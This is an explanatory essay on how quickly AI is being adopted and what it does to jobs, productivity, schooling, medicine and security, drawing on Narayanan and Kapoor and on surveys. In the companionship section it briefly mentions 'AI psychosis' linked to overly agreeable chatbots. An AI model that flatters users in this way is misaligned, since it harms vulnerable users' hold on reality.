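People also change their habits slowly. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Most users could have been getting better answers for months but didn't know to ask for them, or didn't bother. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began picking the model automatically.

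Law and professional rules slow the adoption of AI most where mistakes are dangerous. A doctor who let a chatbot decide on a treatment would risk a malpractice suit. Some institutions also fail to modernize even when the need is obvious. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology.

Bottleneck tasks also hold AI back. Earlier software has already made many office tasks fast, so the remaining delays often come from regulation, which a better model cannot remove.

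### The electrification of factories

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove machines throughout the building by gears and belts. When electricity became available, owners tried replacing only the steam engine, which Narayanan says did not work. The advantage of electricity was that wires could carry it anywhere, so machines could be arranged to suit the work and no longer had to be within reach of a belt.

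Owners eventually laid out their factories around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and governments had to write new labor laws. Narayanan puts the whole process at 40 years. It began slowly, with electric motors supplying only a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened in 1896 (Esposito and Zhang, 2026, *AI and the Two Margins of Work*).

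An insurer that uses AI to draft letters but still puts every claim through the same four steps limits what it can gain, like a factory that replaces its engine and changes nothing else. To gain more, it would have to decide which claims need human review and who is responsible when AI pays a claim by mistake.

The comparison with electrification may overstate how long AI will take to change work. Factory owners had to wait for power lines, buy motors and often rebuild. AI runs on computers that offices already have, and people can use it by typing or speaking. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives both as reasons for AI's rapid spread. An office can also try a new procedure in a week and drop it if it fails. But easy installation does little to speed up changes in law, training or responsibility, so regulated work could still take decades to change.

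### How fast AI is spreading

Esposito and Zhang compare AI with earlier technologies by counting years from each one's first usable product: the Apple II and its rivals in 1977, the commercial internet in 1995 and the language model GPT-2 in 2019.

| Technology | Date | Years since first usable product | Share of workers using it at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1984 | 7 | 25% |
| Computers | 1993 | 16 | 46% |
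| Internet | 1997 | 2 | 16% |
| Internet | 2001 | 6 | 42% |
| Generative AI | Mid-2024 | 5 | 33% |
| Generative AI | Spring 2026 | 7 | 45% |

Counting from the release of GPT-2, AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet and much faster than the computer. But hardly anyone outside the field used GPT-2. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI reached 45 percent adoption at work in about three and a half years, which would put it ahead of the internet as well.

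AI use is even more widespread at home. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, based on a national survey, shows that 55 percent of American adults under 65 used it for personal purposes in spring 2026, up from 46 percent a year earlier.

Firms are further behind in adopting AI. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7 percent of businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10 percent in October 2025. It then began asking about AI use in any part of the business, and the share was 17 percent at first and 24 percent by October 2026. The jump from 10 to 17 percent is probably due more to the broader question than to faster adoption.

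The figures for workers and firms are compatible because most firms are small, and a bakery with three employees counts as much in the firm figure as a bank with 50,000. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* adds that employees may report using AI when their managers do not. A pause in growth can easily look like a plateau. When that article appeared in late 2025, the share of working-age adults who used generative AI at work every day had risen only from 12.1 to 12.6 percent in a year, and some surveys had found declines, but growth then resumed. In professional and technical services, the share of workers who used AI for their jobs rose from 52 percent in spring 2025 to 70 percent a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

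Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures count people who have tried AI, when what matters is how much they use it and for what. Good evidence supports them. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 52 percent of American workers used AI in their jobs but only 15 percent used it daily. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners who had taken the bank's business course, in which 86 percent used AI and 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who take such a course are probably keener on AI than most, so the share of all small firms that have fully integrated it is likely even lower.

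Management also seems to affect how much people use AI at work. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found large differences in AI use between the United States and Europe. Differences in workers and firms explained an important part of this gap, but AI use was also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use it. European firms could close some of the gap with existing models by changing how they manage staff.

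The gap in use between people with high and low education may be smaller for generative AI than it was for the early internet. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compares AI use in 16 European countries in 2025 with internet use in the same countries when a similar share of adults used the internet. The typical gap, in percentage points, was about half as large for AI. The result is less robust when the gap is expressed as a ratio.

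### The missing office jobs

AI's effect on employment should appear first in office work. In November 2026, researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. That was about 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million or so it would have had if the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued (summarized in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

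The estimate depends heavily on that trend. The gap is 4.7 percent of present white-collar employment and built up over roughly seven years, so it would disappear if annual growth after 2019 would have been two thirds of a percentage point below the trend for some other reason. The recent fall is harder to dismiss, since white-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think AI may be part of the cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

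They attribute the gap to hires that firms never made. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a similar pattern in a survey of small firms, which were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off.

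### The slowdown in programming jobs

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) studied occupations that depend on programming, where they expected AI's effect on employment to be clearest. These occupations employ about 3.7 percent of American workers. Employment in them grew by nearly 5 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 percent a year afterwards.

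The slowdown might only mean that coders worked in industries that had stopped growing. To test this, Crane and Soto estimated how many coders each industry would have employed if its coders had grown in number at the same rate as its other workers. If an industry has 100 coders and the number of its other workers grows by 5 percent, the method predicts 105 coders. If there are only 102, something has reduced the demand for coders in particular.

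By this measure, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release. Starting from about 5.7 million coders, that means roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs after three years than there would have been without the slowdown. Many of the people who would have held those jobs would have found other work, some of it also involving programming, so Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy.

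Another possible cause, besides AI, is a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive for American companies. A statistical test for sudden changes in the data pointed to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, although Crane and Soto suspect that it picked up the end of the pandemic. When they made the group of coders somewhat larger or smaller, about half of the results lost statistical significance. But the gap between actual and predicted employment widened mainly from mid-2024, as one would expect if employers took time to learn what AI could do.

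### Why other studies find no effect

The Yale Budget Lab has found no AI-driven changes in the American labor market, according to The Decoder. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

These results do not contradict the evidence on coders. The United States had about 158 million jobs when ChatGPT appeared, so 500,000 is 0.3 percent of the total, and ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide it. Unemployment figures also miss many people whom firms did not hire. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation, so statisticians cannot count them as an unemployed coder.

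Estimates of AI's effect on employment also depend on which workers are compared. Esposito and Zhang cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to other workers. Part of that relative fall could come from job growth among the other workers, so the figure does not measure how many jobs were lost. Esposito and Zhang also cite Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no effect on earnings or hours two years after workers began using AI and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Employers may be keeping their current workers but no longer recruiting new ones.

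Slow adoption makes the total effect even harder to see. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden 50 percent gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. If the same gain spreads over about seven years, hours never fall by more than 0.23 percent, because existing businesses have time to expand and new ones have time to hire. The payroll data rule out the sudden fall, but a dip of 0.23 percent would be indistinguishable in them from no effect.

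New businesses may already be making up for some of the losses. Esposito and Zhang report two studies in which the number of new firms rose by 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI could do more of the work. These firms tend to be small, and many founders work alone at first, so the firms add few jobs for some time.

The evidence suggests that hiring of young people has weakened in some occupations exposed to AI, but not that the total number of jobs has fallen much. AI is probably one cause of the weaker hiring.

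### Productivity in experiments and in firms

In experiments, workers often finish tasks much faster with AI, but employers have seen little change. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69 percent used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported none on employment. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29 percent. Klement on Investing's *High hopes* notes that this is close to Acemoglu's forecast of about 0.1 percent a year.

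The executives expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years and a 0.7 percent cut in jobs. Sixty percent expected no gain, so much of that average comes from the minority who expected large gains. American employees who answered the same questions thought AI would slightly increase employment.

*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, finds the same difference between experiments and official data. It suggests that firms need new processes and further investment before they can benefit fully, and that many still restrict or delay AI use.

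The small amount of time people spend using AI explains much of the gap. Narayanan's slides put the share of American working hours spent using AI at 0.5 to 3.5 percent and the resulting productivity gain at 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI saves about a quarter of the time on the work it assists. If people used the same AI for half of their working hours and saved the same proportion of time, the gain would be 12.5 percent. The real gain would probably be lower, because people tend to start with the tasks where AI helps most.

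The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that since then more workers have begun using AI, and that workers use it more often and save more time. But the savings are workers' own estimates, and an employer gains only if workers put the time to good use.

Some of the money that firms save by using AI is revenue that other firms lose. In the PYMNTS survey, small businesses that often used AI estimated that they saved the equivalent of 16 percent of revenue by paying for less outside help, but lost 7 percent because their own customers used AI instead of them. AI had also created new work, with 14 percent of firms earning money by fixing what it had produced.

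### School, health and companionship

Students adopted AI faster than almost any other group. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at an elite American college, found that 80 percent of students were using it for their studies less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Nearly a third of these users had started in autumn 2024. Men were almost 9 percentage points more likely than women to have started before spring 2023, and the gap persisted.

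Students have adopted AI quickly partly because they can start using it without getting permission or reorganizing a department. Colleges take longer to change their teaching and exams. Adoption rates are also a poor measure of learning, since a student who asks AI to explain a proof and one who asks it to write the proof both count as users. If many students have AI write their answers, teachers can no longer rely on homework to show what a student knows, even if the models get no better.

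Doctors have been more cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for routine jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider second opinions a sensible use of AI, because even an unreliable system can catch errors. Suppose a doctor gets 10 diagnoses wrong out of 200, and a chatbot flags 6 of those along with 20 correct ones. The doctor has to reconsider 26 cases and may correct 6 mistakes. A patient who uses the same chatbot for advice at home has no doctor to recognize the 20 false alarms or notice the 4 mistakes the chatbot missed.

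People have predicted the social effects of AI poorly, and companionship is one example. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", an informal name for cases in which people seem to lose touch with reality after long conversations with an overly agreeable chatbot. By contrast, AI-driven election manipulation had not occurred in the way many people had expected. To keep someone company, a chatbot needs to be available and pleasant, as the systems of 2025 already were, but it does not need general intelligence.

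### Persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In experiments, AI has matched or beaten people at persuasion. This is evidence against the prediction but does not quite refute it, because changing someone's opinion on a policy is easier than persuading them to give their savings to a swindler.

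Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about forecasting political events such as elections. A chess computer beats people because it can calculate far more moves. The two researchers think forecasting offers much less to calculate, so a trained team with simple software can already get almost everything out of the available evidence. If so, a more capable system would add little, and any improvement in forecasts would come mainly from better polls.

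Current AI systems could still change politics by making persuasion cheap. Even if a chatbot argued no better than a canvasser, a campaign that can afford to canvass only a few streets could use one to talk to anyone willing.

### Institutions that have to check the results

AI makes it easy to write research papers and to look for flaws in software. People still have to check the papers and install the fixes, which can take far longer.

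Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scientific research is so competitive that gains from AI feed an arms race and do little for society. Researchers who double their output of papers gain no advantage if their rivals do the same. If the number of reviewers doesn't change, each paper gets half as much review time.

Computer security faces a similar problem. In June, organizations disclosed a record number of serious software flaws, which gave defenders a chance to repair them. But a repair protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. Wider use of present AI models could lead to such repairs every week, even if the models don't improve, and a small firm without technical staff may then fall behind.

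The Tribune reports that about 74 percent of the small-firm owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it. At such a firm, an employee could send a customer an AI-drafted contract that nobody had read.

### Which changes need better AI

The table separates changes that wider use of current AI systems could bring from those that would probably require more capable or more reliable systems.

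| Area | Wider use of present systems | More capable or reliable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Transcribed notes and second opinions | Diagnosis without a doctor's review |
| Software | Agents that work under a programmer's supervision | Very large programs that no expert has to check |
| Office work | Faster drafting and fewer junior hires | Replacement of experienced staff in open-ended work |
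| Education | Help with homework, and new kinds of exam | A tutor that learns how a pupil thinks over several years |
| Security | Frequent discovery of flaws in common software | Repairs that are safe to install without human review |

Some items in the right-hand column would require more than better AI. Even if a system diagnosed illness more accurately than any doctor, a hospital could not use it without a doctor until lawmakers and insurers had settled who pays for its mistakes.

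Narayanan speculates that instead of billions of users sharing one program, people might have software made for each person or team, which would greatly reduce the need for software companies. This would require agents that could write programs of ten million lines without filling them with bugs and security flaws. If AI plateaued at its present level, teams could have small tools made to order but would still buy large programs from specialists.

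The fall in junior hiring does not depend on AI getting better, and a plateau could make its consequences worse. Suppose a firm usually hires ten trainees a year, and half of them become senior staff after eight years. If AI does enough of the routine work for the firm to hire only five, the firm saves money immediately and sees no other effect for eight years. After that, it gains two or three new senior people a year instead of five. AI might be able to fill that gap by then if it keeps improving, but if it stays at its present level, it could do the trainees' work and not the senior staff's. The firm would then have too few people who know enough to check the AI's work.
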